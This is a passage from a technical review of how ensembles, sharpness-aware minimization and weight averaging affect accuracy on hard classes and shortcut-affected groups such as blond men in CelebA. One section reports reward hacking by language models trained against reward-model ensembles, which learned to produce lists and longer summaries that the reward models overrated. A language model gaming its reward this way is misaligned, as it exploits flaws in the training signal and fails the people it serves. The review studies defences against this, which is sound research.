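| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 16.6 → 24.8 | 49.3 → 56.5 | 84.2 → 86.6 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.0 → 28.1 | 55.0 → 60.4 | 86.2 → 87.4 |
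| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 26.2 → 38.7 | 60.4 → 67.0 | 89.2 → 90.3 |

Across the twelve combinations of dataset and architecture, accuracy rose by between 5.2 and 12.9 points on the worst ten classes and by between 1.1 and 3.9 on the best ten. Ko and colleagues mostly report the gains as ratios, which makes the difference look larger. The largest is a 55% improvement on TinyImageNet, where accuracy on the worst ten classes rose from 15.2% to 23.6%.

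Part of the contrast arises because the best classes have little room to improve. On TinyImageNet, the worst ten classes gained within roughly a point of what the average class gained, for every architecture except VGG16. The ranking can also reverse when gains are measured as the share of errors the ensemble removes. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the ensemble removed 27% of the errors on the best ten classes and 19% on the worst ten. By this measure, the best classes gained more in nine of the twelve combinations.

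The choice of classes probably exaggerates the gap as well. The worst ten classes are those on which the baseline network itself did worst, and some of them will have come out badly in that one run by chance. A second network with the same settings would probably do a little better on them without any averaging, and a little worse on the best ten.

A more robust finding is that average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, while accuracy on the worst ten classes was still improving at 20. In runs with up to 50 networks, those classes kept improving, but more and more slowly. One would expect this on examples where the right answer has only a narrow lead. If networks are independently right 90% of the time on a two-way choice, a majority vote of five is right 99% of the time. If they are right 55% of the time, a vote of five is right 59% of the time and a vote of 51 about 76%.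 Adding networks only until average accuracy stops rising therefore means stopping too early for the hard classes.

### Twenty networks on CelebA

Ko and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 networks to tell blond from dark hair on CelebA, the only dataset in their paper with one of the standard shortcut groups. Average accuracy rose from 92.02% for one network to 94.04% for the ensemble, and accuracy on the protected group rose from 9.44% to 21.80%.

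They describe that group as the attribute "male", but the figure cannot be the accuracy on all men. About 98% of the men in the test set are not blond, so a network that called every man "not blond" would score about 98%. Their chart captions refer to blond men, and 9.44% matches 17 of the 180 blond men in the test set.

The ensemble correctly classified about 39 of the 180 blond men, more than twice as many as a single model, but still got about 141 wrong. The best ensemble reported gained 14.99 points on this group, which would bring the total to about 44. Blond men also account for very little of the rise in average accuracy. A two-point rise on 19,962 test images is about 400 more correct answers, of which 22 were for blond men.

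The baseline is strangely low. Sagawa and colleagues got 41.1% on the worst group with a single fine-tuned ResNet-50, and *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 46.9% for ordinary training and about 89% for group DRO, which uses group labels. The ensemble of twenty networks therefore did about half as well on blond men as a single ordinarily trained network did in these papers. Pretraining might explain the gap, but the appendix to *FAIR-Ensemble* gives training details for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and none for CelebA, so it is unclear whether the networks started from pretrained weights. It is also unclear whether an ensemble of stronger networks would show the same doubling.

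Another reason to be careful with the 9.44% is that a majority vote in a two-class task can at most double its members' average accuracy. Members averaging 9.44% could therefore reach only 18.9% by voting, yet the ensemble reached 21.80%. The baseline network may have been less accurate on blond men than the ensemble's members, which would have to average at least 10.9% to reach that figure by voting. In that case, some of the reported gain comes from a baseline that was weak by chance. Alternatively, averaging the predicted probabilities may have worked better than voting would have, because it lets a few confident networks outweigh many less confident ones.

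Tiny groups cause even more trouble in the paper's experiments on census data, which predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000. Ko and colleagues report that accuracy for high earners in the category "Amer-Indian-Eskimo" rises by 2.53 points from 26.32%, with a spread of 4.73 points between repetitions. An accuracy of 26.32% is 5 out of 19, and the decision trees in the same experiment score 63.16% on this group, which is 12 out of 19. If the group has 19 people, the gain is about half a person. The largest gain for the decision trees is 3.84 points, for high earners in the category "Other". It starts from 48%, or 12 out of 25, and would be about one person in a group of 25.

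### Classes that are hard and groups that a shortcut misleads

Ko and colleagues explain the unequal gains by disagreement. They measure it as churn, the share of test examples on which two networks predict different classes:

$$C(f_1,f_2)=\Pr\big(\hat y_1(x)\neq\hat y_2(x)\big)$$

For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, pairs of networks disagreed on 39.9% of the images from the worst ten classes and 7.8% of those from the best ten. On TinyImageNet the figures were 33.2% and 9.2%. Across architectures, this disagreement, called churn, correlated with the improvement in accuracy from ensembling at 0.975 on CIFAR-100 and 0.93 on TinyImageNet. From this they conclude that single networks' failures on the worst classes are not systemic, and that averaging can therefore overcome them.

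That conclusion fits CIFAR-100 better than TinyImageNet. If two networks disagree on 33.2% of the images, they agree on 66.8%. The baseline ResNet-18 was right on only 16.6% of these images, so if its peers were about as accurate, two networks were both right on at most 16.6%. They therefore chose the same wrong class, out of 200, on at least 50% of the images. On CIFAR-100 the same calculation gives a minimum of only 10%. Networks can thus disagree often on a set of classes and still share many errors. The ensemble's accuracy of 24.8% on the worst TinyImageNet classes suggests that shared errors were the larger part.

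The worst CIFAR-100 classes include boy, girl, man, otter, seal and lizard. These are hard because they look like other classes, and a small difference between training runs can change the prediction. With many classes, the members' errors can also be split among several wrong answers, leaving the right one ahead, as with the brown dog on grass. Errors on a blond man can't be split this way because there is only one wrong answer.

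A shortcut also limits how much the networks can disagree. If two networks are each right on 9.44% of blond men, they can disagree on at most 18.9% of them, and both wrongly answer "not blond" for at least 81%. Ko and colleagues report churn for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet but not for CelebA, so they don't give the actual disagreement on blond men, which would be more useful here than this bound.

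Their tests of where disagreement comes from support this. The order of the training images was the main source of variation between runs. With the order fixed, changing the starting weights or the random alterations had little effect. In most combinations of dataset and architecture, varying only the order even gave a smaller gap between the best and worst classes than varying everything. Reshuffling CelebA can change which borderline images a network gets right. But 94% of its blond training images show women in any order, so reshuffling doesn't discourage a network from treating a male face as evidence of dark hair.

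Networks that rely on a shortcut do not always agree, though. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in networks that learn shortcuts, describes small ensembles trained on coloured digits. When colour matched the label on every training image, the members disagreed with full confidence on nearly all test samples. Accuracy on digits without the shortcut was 41%, against 95% when only half the training images were coloured. A missing shortcut probably has a different effect from a misleading one. When the cue is missing, each network has to use something else, and different networks may use different things. A misleading cue, such as a forest behind a gull, biases every network that uses the background towards the same wrong answer.

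Ensembles helped more on degraded images. Ko and colleagues also tested them on a version of the CIFAR-100 test set with 19 kinds of corruption, such as snow and noise, at five levels of severity. The largest relative gain for the worst ten classes was 20% at the mildest level and 40% at the most severe. Such corruptions are closer to diversity shift than to a reversed shortcut, so the result fits Ramé and colleagues' theory.

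### Unequal gains on faces and chest X-rays

Schweighofer and colleagues were inspired by *FAIR-Ensemble* but defined groups by age, gender and race. They trained 1,000 networks with five architectures and combined them into ensembles of ten. Some networks learned to predict age, gender or race from faces in FairFace, a dataset balanced across these attributes, and were tested on FairFace and UTKFace, another face dataset. Others learned to identify chest X-rays from CheXpert that show no medical finding. Each attribute has two values (under 40 or not, male or female, white or non-white), and when a network predicts one attribute, the other two define the groups.

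Instead of comparing accuracies, they compared how often the two groups get the positive answer. Write $A=1$ for the advantaged group. The statistical parity difference (SPD) and the equal opportunity difference (EOD) are

$$\text{SPD}=\Pr(\hat y=1\mid A=1)-\Pr(\hat y=1\mid A=0)$$

$$\text{EOD}=\Pr(\hat y=1\mid y=1,A=1)-\Pr(\hat y=1\mid y=1,A=0)$$

SPD counts all positive answers and EOD only the correct ones. A third measure averages the gaps in correct and incorrect positive answers. For all three, zero means equal treatment. The table gives the change from an average member to the ensemble of ten ResNet-50 networks, in percentage points:

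| Test data, target / groups | Accuracy | SPD | EOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, age / gender | +2.2 | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| FairFace, age / race | +2.2 | +0.9 | +1.2 |
| FairFace, gender / age | +1.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| UTKFace, age / gender | +1.5 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| UTKFace, race / age | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| CheXpert, no finding / age | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.8 |

For CheXpert, the accuracy column contains the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

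The largest changes widened the gap between the groups. In the first row, the ensemble raised the SPD from 17.3 points for single networks to 19.4. Most of the unequal effects occurred where single networks were already unequal, and adding the second network caused the largest change. In some cases, such as the third row, the ensemble treated the groups slightly more equally than its members did.

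Splitting the first row by label as well as gender gives the same kind of groups as in Waterbirds. Among people with the positive label, ten networks were more accurate than one for men but no more accurate for women, even though average accuracy on the task rose by 2.2 points. Women with the negative label gained more accuracy than men did, but that made positive predictions rarer for women overall.

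Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the unequal gains to the members' predictions being more diverse for some groups than for others. They tested this with an artificial task in which networks had to tell T-shirts from shirts, given two pictures per input. For one group the two pictures were identical, and for the other they were different pictures of the same kind of garment, so a network could rely on either or both. Ensembling raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but EOD also rose, from 8.0 to 13.3 points. All of the improvement came from the group with two different pictures, and the other group showed no significant change.

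In a second version, one group got a picture plus random noise, and the other got a picture plus a blend of noise and a second picture. When the blend was all noise, the groups were identical, and ensembling raised accuracy by 0.5 points and lowered EOD by 0.4. With 20% of the second picture in the blend, ensembling raised accuracy by 1.7 points and EOD by 1.4. With 40%, it raised them by 2.5 and 3.7 points, and with the full second picture, by 3.0 and 5.5. This is good evidence that diversity causes the inequality. As with the 32 coloured patches that Lin and colleagues used, averaging helped where different networks could rely on different evidence.

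Their remedy, called Hardt post-processing, leaves the networks unchanged and gives each group its own cutoff for a positive answer, chosen on validation data. It suits ensembles because their predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies better than a single network's, so each group has a clear best cutoff. For single networks predicting age, any cutoff between 0.2 and 0.8 gave about the same accuracy. On FairFace, with gender as the target and age as the group, the method cut the ensemble's SPD from 14.2 to 5.5 points while lowering accuracy by only 0.2 points. On UTKFace, with cutoffs still chosen on FairFace, SPD fell only from 18.1 to 11.7 points. Weighting the ensemble members unequally brought no reliable improvement.

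A lower cutoff for men might help with CelebA too. The ensemble could then label a blond man correctly even if every member gave "blond" a probability below one half, which plain averaging cannot do. But non-blond men outnumber blond men 42 to 1 in the test set, so even a small rise in the error rate on non-blond men would add many errors. The classifier would also need to know each person's gender.

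### Why the two verdicts differ

The measurements conflict less than the conclusions do. Schweighofer and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly for both groups in all 15 of their tasks. If fairness means making accuracy for the worst-off group as high as possible, their ensembles were fairer than single networks, as they acknowledge in an appendix.

An ensemble can look more or less fair than a single model depending on the measure. Suppose it raises accuracy from 80% to 84% on one group and from 60% to 63% on another. It looks less fair by the gap between the groups, which widens from 20 to 21 points, and neutral by relative improvement, which is 5% for both. It looks more fair by worst-group accuracy, which rises three points.

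The papers also study different kinds of groups. Ko and colleagues mostly picked classes because a network did badly on them, and those were also the classes on which networks disagreed. Networks may disagree a lot or a little on a group defined by age or gender, and in the artificial task with garments they disagreed more on the advantaged group. Both papers attribute the gain to disagreement, but the disagreement won't necessarily be in the group that needs help.

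The FairFace and CIFAR-100 experiments don't closely match the shortcut setting. FairFace is balanced by design, and single networks classify around 80% to 90% of its faces correctly, so no group has accuracy close to 9%. The hard classes of CIFAR-100 share no cue that points to the wrong answer. The CelebA experiment is therefore the most direct evidence, though it has only 180 men and a weak baseline.

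### Reward models with the same blind spots

A similar problem arises when language models are trained on human preferences, with a reward model scoring their responses. The language model can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, which is known as reward hacking. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five reward models as a defence. When the reward model picked the best of many candidate summaries, its pick beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which may inflate all three figures. But all the members still overrated some of the same things. After training against the ensemble, about half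 of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. A shared error does more harm here than in an image classifier, because training moves the language model towards the responses that all the members overrate. Later work has looked for ensembles that need less compute or have more varied members. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with their own small sets of adapted weights throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in a final linear layer.

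### The missing measurement on Waterbirds

Neither *FAIR-Ensemble* nor the study of faces and X-rays includes Waterbirds, and group-by-group results for a plain ensemble on it are hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026. The ensemble in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) instead consists of many classifiers on top of one shared network, each trained to rely on different features and examples from the others. Across nine datasets, it often beat the previous best worst-group accuracy, but its members differ by design, so the result is little evidence about networks that differ only by chance.

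A plain ensemble may well do better on Waterbirds than on CelebA. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* lists a worst-group accuracy of 74.9% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, so a single network is right on most images even in its worst group, while on CelebA it is right on fewer than half. How much voting helps depends on whether different networks miss the same quarter of the images, which the 74.9% doesn't show. To find out, it would be enough to train ten networks the ordinary way and count how many of them classify each of the 642 waterbirds on land correctly.

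## SAM and weight averaging on Waterbirds and CelebA

There is less group-by-group evidence for SAM than for ensembles, and even less for weight averaging. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA for a method closely related to SAM. Springer and colleagues measured how SAM itself changes a network's internal features. SAM seems to improve those features, but there is little evidence that it improves the final classifier's worst-group accuracy.

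### A SAM variant measured on the worst group

The relative is adaptive SAM (ASAM), which corrects a technical weakness of the original. Two networks can compute the same function with differently scaled weights, yet one can count as much sharper than the other. For example, take a network whose output is the product of two weights. The pairs (10, 0.1) and (1, 1) both give an output of 1, but adding 0.05 to the second weight raises the output to 1.5 in the first case and 1.05 in the second. ASAM scales each step to the size of the parameter:

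$$\epsilon^*=\rho\,\frac{T_\theta^2\,\nabla L(\theta)}{\|T_\theta\,\nabla L(\theta)\|}$$

where $T_\theta$ contains the sizes of the parameters. A step of 5% of the second weight gives an output of 1.05 in both cases.

The paper also combines ASAM with group DRO, under the name ASGDRO, and compares both methods with figures quoted from earlier work. A second set of baselines comes from Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). All the networks in the table are ResNet-50, and accuracies are in percent:

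| Method | Runs | Choice of settings | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, quoted | – | in earlier papers | 97.0 | 63.7 | 94.9 | 47.8 |
| ERM, Izmailov and colleagues | 3 | no tuning for the worst group | – | 68.8 | – | 44 |
| ASAM | 3 | validation worst group | 97.4 | 72.4 | 93.6 | 43.3 |
| Group DRO, quoted | – | in earlier papers | 91.8 | 90.6 | 92.1 | 87.2 |
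| Group DRO, Izmailov and colleagues | 3 | validation worst group | – | 90.6 | – | 91 |
| ASGDRO | 3 | validation worst group | 92.6 | 91.0 | 92.9 | 90.0 |

Compared with the quoted baseline, ASAM's worst-group accuracy is 8.7 points higher on Waterbirds and 4.5 points lower on CelebA. Neither difference is convincing, because the results of ordinary training vary about as much from paper to paper. On Waterbirds, ASAM's 72.4% is within the range of the main baselines in other papers, 60.0% to 74.9%, and *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports a baseline of 70.7% with a spread of 3.3 points. On CelebA, ASAM's 43.3% is within the range of published baselines, 41.1% to 47.8%, and the 4.5-point loss amounts to about eight photographs of blond men.

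The selection rule also favours ASAM. The experimenters kept the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels that a user of SAM would not usually have. For Waterbirds, they searched 72 combinations of radius, batch size, learning rate and penalty on large parameters. A search that large can by itself find a network that does unusually well on a small group.

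The choice of optimizer can also change the baseline. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Adam gave significantly better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. The ASAM networks for Waterbirds and CelebA used SGD, so a fair test would also have to show that ASAM beats simply switching to Adam.

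ASAM's results on the same two text datasets are mildly positive. The task in CivilComments is to recognize toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity. Worst-group accuracy was 61.6% with ASAM and 56.0% with the quoted baseline. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" are a shortcut for contradiction. Worst-group accuracy there was 68.6% with ASAM and 67.9% with the baseline.

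The largest gain is on a version of ColoredMNIST, where worst-group accuracy rose from 0.0% to 34.1%. That is still below the 50% or so that random guessing would score in every group, since the task has two classes, and group DRO reached 68.6%. ASAM seems to have weakened the network's reliance on colour without getting it to use the digit's shape reliably.

### A matched comparison

On another synthetic dataset, the same paper ran ordinary training and ASAM side by side. Each image shows a digit whose colour and shape both determine its class. A white box in one of two corners is the shortcut. Its position goes with the class in 95% of the training images, and the test set reverses this link. With colour and shape both present, every method scored at least 97%. The experimenters then removed the colour, so the network had to use the shape:

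| Accuracy (%) | Shape and misleading box | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.6 ± 9.9 | 57.4 ± 2.6 |
| ASAM | 34.8 ± 8.4 | 57.1 ± 1.9 |
| Group DRO | 57.5 ± 2.1 | 61.4 ± 1.0 |
| ASGDRO | 66.6 ± 5.6 | 69.2 ± 6.2 |

ASAM made no difference. Both networks had learned the colour, and without it their predictions mostly followed the box. This counts somewhat against the idea that SAM makes a network learn a harder feature alongside an easier one, since shape is the harder feature here and either feature is enough on its own. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the ASAM network may have represented shape better without its final layer using it, and ASAM may behave differently from SAM.

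ASGDRO's results also vary widely between runs (the ± figures). In the last column, it leads group DRO by 7.8 points, with a spread of 6.2.

### Curvature in the minority groups

The paper also measured how sharp the loss is for the minority groups of Waterbirds, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. This is the curvature in the steepest direction:

| Method | Majority groups | Minority groups |
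|---|---|---|
| ERM | 990 | 4,894 |
| ASAM | 972 | 5,475 |
| Group DRO | 131 | 447 |
| ASGDRO | 107 | 342 |

After ordinary training, the loss is about five times as sharp on the minority groups as on the majority groups, and ASAM does not flatten it. ASAM targets a rescaled form of sharpness, so the raw eigenvalue need not fall, but a rise is still surprising. Group DRO does not aim for flatness, yet it leaves the minority groups with less than a tenth of the curvature. At least in these networks, giving the minority groups more weight flattened their loss far more than training for a flat average loss did.

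For all groups together, the paper gives eigenvalues of 2,265 for ordinary training and 2,624 for ASAM. These can't describe the training mix. If minority images have a weight of 5%, the largest eigenvalue for ordinary training can be at most

$$0.95\times990+0.05\times4{,}894\approx1{,}185$$

The measurement probably used data with a larger share of minority images, so it doesn't show whether ASAM flattened the loss it was minimizing.

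### Adding flatness to group DRO

ASGDRO computes the uphill step from the average loss, as ASAM does, but then minimizes the loss of the worst group at the perturbed point:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta+\epsilon^*)$$

Every group gets the same perturbation. The paper argues that using separate perturbations would make the comparison between groups unstable, because the size of a group's loss affects how flat it appears.

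ASGDRO improves on the quoted group DRO figures by 0.4 points on Waterbirds, 2.8 on CelebA, 1.4 on CivilComments and 1.3 on MultiNLI. The CelebA gain disappears if ASGDRO's 90.0% is compared with the 91% that Izmailov and colleagues report for group DRO. Flatness may therefore add a little to group DRO, but group DRO accounts for nearly all of the improvement over ordinary training.

Newer work has also produced group-aware versions of SAM. *FairSAM* (2025) compares its own method with ordinary SAM, group DRO and a version that applies SAM only to the disadvantaged group. It studies fairness on corrupted images, not spurious correlations, so it doesn't establish how SAM affects accuracy on waterbirds on land or blond men.

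### What SAM does to the features

Springer and colleagues looked at the network's internal features rather than its answers. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on each dataset, with and without SAM, and repeated each experiment with four random seeds. They then fitted linear probes to data in which all four groups were equally common. One probe predicted the core feature and the other the shortcut. The table gives error rates in percent, with the standard deviation over the seeds:

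| Error (%) | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: bird type (core) | 11.7 ± 2.3 | 7.8 ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds: background (shortcut) | 21.8 ± 1.0 | 19.7 ± 2.0 |
| CelebA: hair colour (core) | 10.9 ± 1.2 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| CelebA: gender (shortcut) | 20.9 ± 0.9 | 15.1 ± 1.1 |

SAM improved accuracy on all four features. On Waterbirds, it removed a third of the errors on bird type, but the improvement on the background was hardly larger than the spread between runs. On CelebA, the gain was larger for the shortcut, gender (5.8 points), than for hair colour (2.2 points).

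Background and gender count as the harder features because their error rates are higher. This doesn't show that backgrounds are intrinsically harder to recognize than birds, since the network was trained directly on the core feature, which is the label itself.

Springer and colleagues avoid this problem in their CIFAR-MNIST experiment. Each input joins a photograph of a plane or car to a digit, and the two always go together in training, so either could equally well serve as the label. SAM lowered the error on the photograph from 12.7% to 10.2%, while the error on the digit was 0.1% with or without SAM. This supports the claim that SAM helps with a neglected feature, though the gain is modest.

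For Waterbirds and CelebA, the experimenters tried four learning rates with ordinary training and the same four combined with several radii with SAM, which gave SAM more chances to find good settings. They also shrank the photographs to 96 × 96 pixels for Waterbirds and 64 × 64 for CelebA to save computation, so the error rates may be higher than at full size.

Springer and colleagues report no worst-group accuracy in either the main text or the appendices. A probe's error is an average over four equally common groups, so when the average is 7.8%, the error in the worst group could be anywhere from 7.8% to 31%. The probe also replaces the trained final layer, which may still rely on the background.

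The ordinary test error also doesn't show whether the worst group got better or worse. It fell from 5.2% to 4.6% on Waterbirds and from 4.7% to 4.3% on CelebA, but Springer and colleagues weighted the groups by their training shares. With those weights, the error for waterbirds on land would have to drop by 51 points to account alone for the fall on Waterbirds, and the error for blond men would have to drop by 47 points to do the same on CelebA. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from other groups.

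### Good features and a bad final layer

How much better features are worth depends on what was wrong in the first place. Izmailov and colleagues separated the features from the final layer by training networks in several ways and then refitting only the last layer on held-out data with balanced groups. For Waterbirds, that meant 133 images from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent before and after refitting:

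| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69 → 91 | 91 → 90 |
| CelebA | 44 → 89 | 91 → 91 |
| MultiNLI | 68 → 73 | 74 → 73 |
| CivilComments | 61 → 79 | 80 → 77 |

On CelebA, refitting the final layer raises ordinary training from 44% to 89% without changing the features. The features already contained the information needed to recognize blond men, but the original final layer gave too much weight to other information. Group DRO gains almost nothing from refitting, and its features are no better than those from ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO succeeds mainly by finding a better final layer.

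This limits what one can expect from SAM. If ordinary features already support worst-group accuracy of 91% on Waterbirds and 89% on CelebA, better features can add only a few points once the last layer is corrected. Without that correction, better features may make no difference. SAM could still improve the last layer, since it affects every layer during training, but the probes would not detect that.

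#### Pretraining and architecture

Much of the network's ability to recognize birds comes from pretraining rather than from Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, kept its features fixed and fitted a last layer to the balanced data, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. Fine-tuning the features on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. With a larger network, ConvNext Large, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same kinds of bird, worst-group accuracy was 94% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it.

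Without pretraining, a ResNet-50 reached only 56% on Waterbirds after refitting, whereas four kinds of pretraining gave 85% to 94%. On CelebA, which has far more training images, the randomly initialized network reached 86% and the pretrained ones 87% to 89%. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features.

That advice applies to the SAM probes as well. Springer and colleagues used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so a lower probe error on bird type in Waterbirds could mean that the network learned more about birds with SAM than with SGD, or that it lost less of what it had learned in pretraining. The same question arises for gender in CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning often made gender harder to read from the features. If SAM slowed this loss, gender would be easier to read than after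 SGD, even if the network had learned nothing new about it. Probing the pretrained network before fine-tuning would distinguish the two explanations, but Springer and colleagues report results only for the networks trained with SGD and SAM.

Across 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, average accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy after refitting almost perfectly. The relationship was less regular before refitting. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the best worst-group accuracy, 51%, with an average accuracy of 95.45%, while the largest ConvNext had a higher average, 96.2%, but a lower worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, many networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% regardless of their average. Higher average accuracy was therefore a good sign of better features, but it did not reliably indicate that the original classifier used them better.

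#### Regularization

Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, can improve the classifier without improving the features. On Waterbirds and CelebA, stronger weight decay made the original last layer rely less on the shortcut, but refitting that layer showed that the features were no better and sometimes worse. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had a worst-group accuracy about five points below that of the best setting, but it was the best of those tested after the last layer was refitted.

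Data augmentation made little difference on Waterbirds and CelebA, except that randomly blanking out a rectangle of the image made the learned bird features worse on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the rectangle covers the bird more easily than the background, which pushes the network to rely on the background. They tested neither SAM nor network ensembles, and they list ensembling as future work.

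Regularization and SAM may therefore have opposite effects. Weight decay improved the final layer and left the features much the same, while SAM improved the features and has an uncertain effect on the final layer. Distinguishing a method's effect on the features from its effect on the final layer requires worst-group accuracy both before and after refitting that layer. For SAM on Waterbirds and CelebA, only the ASAM experiment provides the accuracy before refitting.

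### The missing figures for weight averaging

None of the SWAD, DiWA or WiSE-FT experiments described so far includes worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA. The ASAM paper's experiments on these datasets do not include SWA, moving averages or model soups. Papers on other subjects may include worst-group results for averaged weights, especially for moving averages, which take little extra compute in almost any training run.

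To make refitting more stable, Izmailov and colleagues fit the last layer ten times on different balanced subsets and average the ten sets of weights. For a linear layer, averaging weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging outputs. This averaging does not test SWA or SWAD, because all ten layers use the same features and learn from balanced data, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

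Their results on early stopping are more relevant. On Waterbirds, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 91% at its best checkpoint and 68% at the end of training. Refitting the final layer reduced this gap to about two points, so the features were still useful, but the original final layer had come to rely more on the shortcut. If the same happens in ordinary training, averaging late checkpoints would average final layers that already have this problem. SWAD's stopping rule might not prevent this, because it depends on the average validation loss, which could keep falling while performance on the worst group declines.

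A useful experiment would therefore save checkpoints throughout an ordinary training run and measure each group's accuracy for the single checkpoints and their average. It would need to recompute the batch-normalization statistics for the averaged network before testing it. Refitting the last layer of both the single and the averaged network would then show whether any gain came from the features.

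WiSE-FT needs a separate test because one of the two networks it averages has never been fine-tuned on the shortcut data. The pretrained network can still do poorly on some groups, though. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) adds small trainable modules to pretrained networks and reports that worst-group accuracy rises by 33.7 to 61.7 points, depending on the network, so it must have been about 66% or lower before. Averaging in the pretrained weights could therefore weaken a shortcut learned during fine-tuning, but it could also restore a weakness that fine-tuning had removed.

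## Comparisons across benchmarks: why average gains do not carry over

The two large benchmark comparisons best suited to testing weight averaging against spurious correlations are *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021), which compared 16 training algorithms on seven datasets, and *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compared 20 on twelve. Neither included weight averaging, an output ensemble, SAM or any other method that seeks flatness, so they do not supply the missing figures for weight averaging. They are still useful because they test whether success on one kind of shift, or on one measure of accuracy, carries over to another.

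### How OoD-Bench measures shift

Ye and colleagues look at the features of an image that do not determine its label, written $z$. These have a distribution $p$ in the training data and $q$ in the test data. Let $S$ be the set of features that occur in only one of the two, and $T$ the set that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

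The first quantity is diversity shift and the second is correlation shift. Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives less weight to features that are rare in either dataset.

Correlation shift here depends on the shortcut feature alone, $p(y\mid z)$, and not on the whole image. Waterbirds therefore has a correlation shift in this sense, though it has none in the stricter sense of the theorem by Ramé and colleagues. Take the background as $z$ and make the two kinds of bird equally common, since Ye and colleagues also balance the classes. Each background then makes up half of both datasets. A water background goes with a waterbird 95% of the time in training and 50% of the time in testing, so

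$$D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\,(0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.9)=0.45$$

and the diversity shift is zero.

Nobody can list all the features of real photographs, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two quantities. They train a network to tell from an image and its label whether the example comes from the training or the test data. To succeed, the network has to find features that differ between the two datasets in how often they occur or in how they relate to the label. They then estimate the distributions of these features and approximate the integrals by sampling.

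They checked the method on versions of ColoredMNIST with known shifts. When the link between colour and digit changed from 10% in training to 90%, 70%, 50% or 30% in testing, the formula gives shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18, which are 10% to 20% too low but in the right order. The results for the main datasets, with standard errors, were:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
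|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.00 |
| ColoredMNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |

The first four datasets are from DomainBed. SWAD raised average accuracy on them, and they contain little or no correlation shift. The table uses an altered version of CelebA with a stronger shortcut than usual. In its two training sets, women make up 96% and 92% of the people with blond hair, and men make up the same shares of the people with other hair. The test set has 362 images of each group.

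The exact values are less reliable than the overall pattern. The estimated diversity shift for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, was 1.07 ± 0.80, although the maximum is 1. ImageNet-V2, a second test set for ImageNet that looks almost the same as the original, had an estimated correlation shift of 0.49, higher than CelebA's, which is hard to interpret without knowing which feature is responsible.

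### Rankings under the two kinds of shift

Ye and colleagues then trained all 16 algorithms on four datasets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. On each dataset, an algorithm scored +1 if its accuracy was above the error range of ordinary training (ERM), −1 if it was below and 0 if it was inside. These are the totals for ordinary training and the five algorithms that beat it on one kind of shift, with some of the accuracies in percent:

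| Method | Score, diversity shift | Score, correlation shift | PACS | ColoredMNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0 | 0 | 81.5 | 29.9 | 87.2 |
| RSC | +2 | −1 | 82.8 | 28.6 | 85.9 |
| MMD | +2 | −1 | 81.7 | 50.7 | 86.0 |
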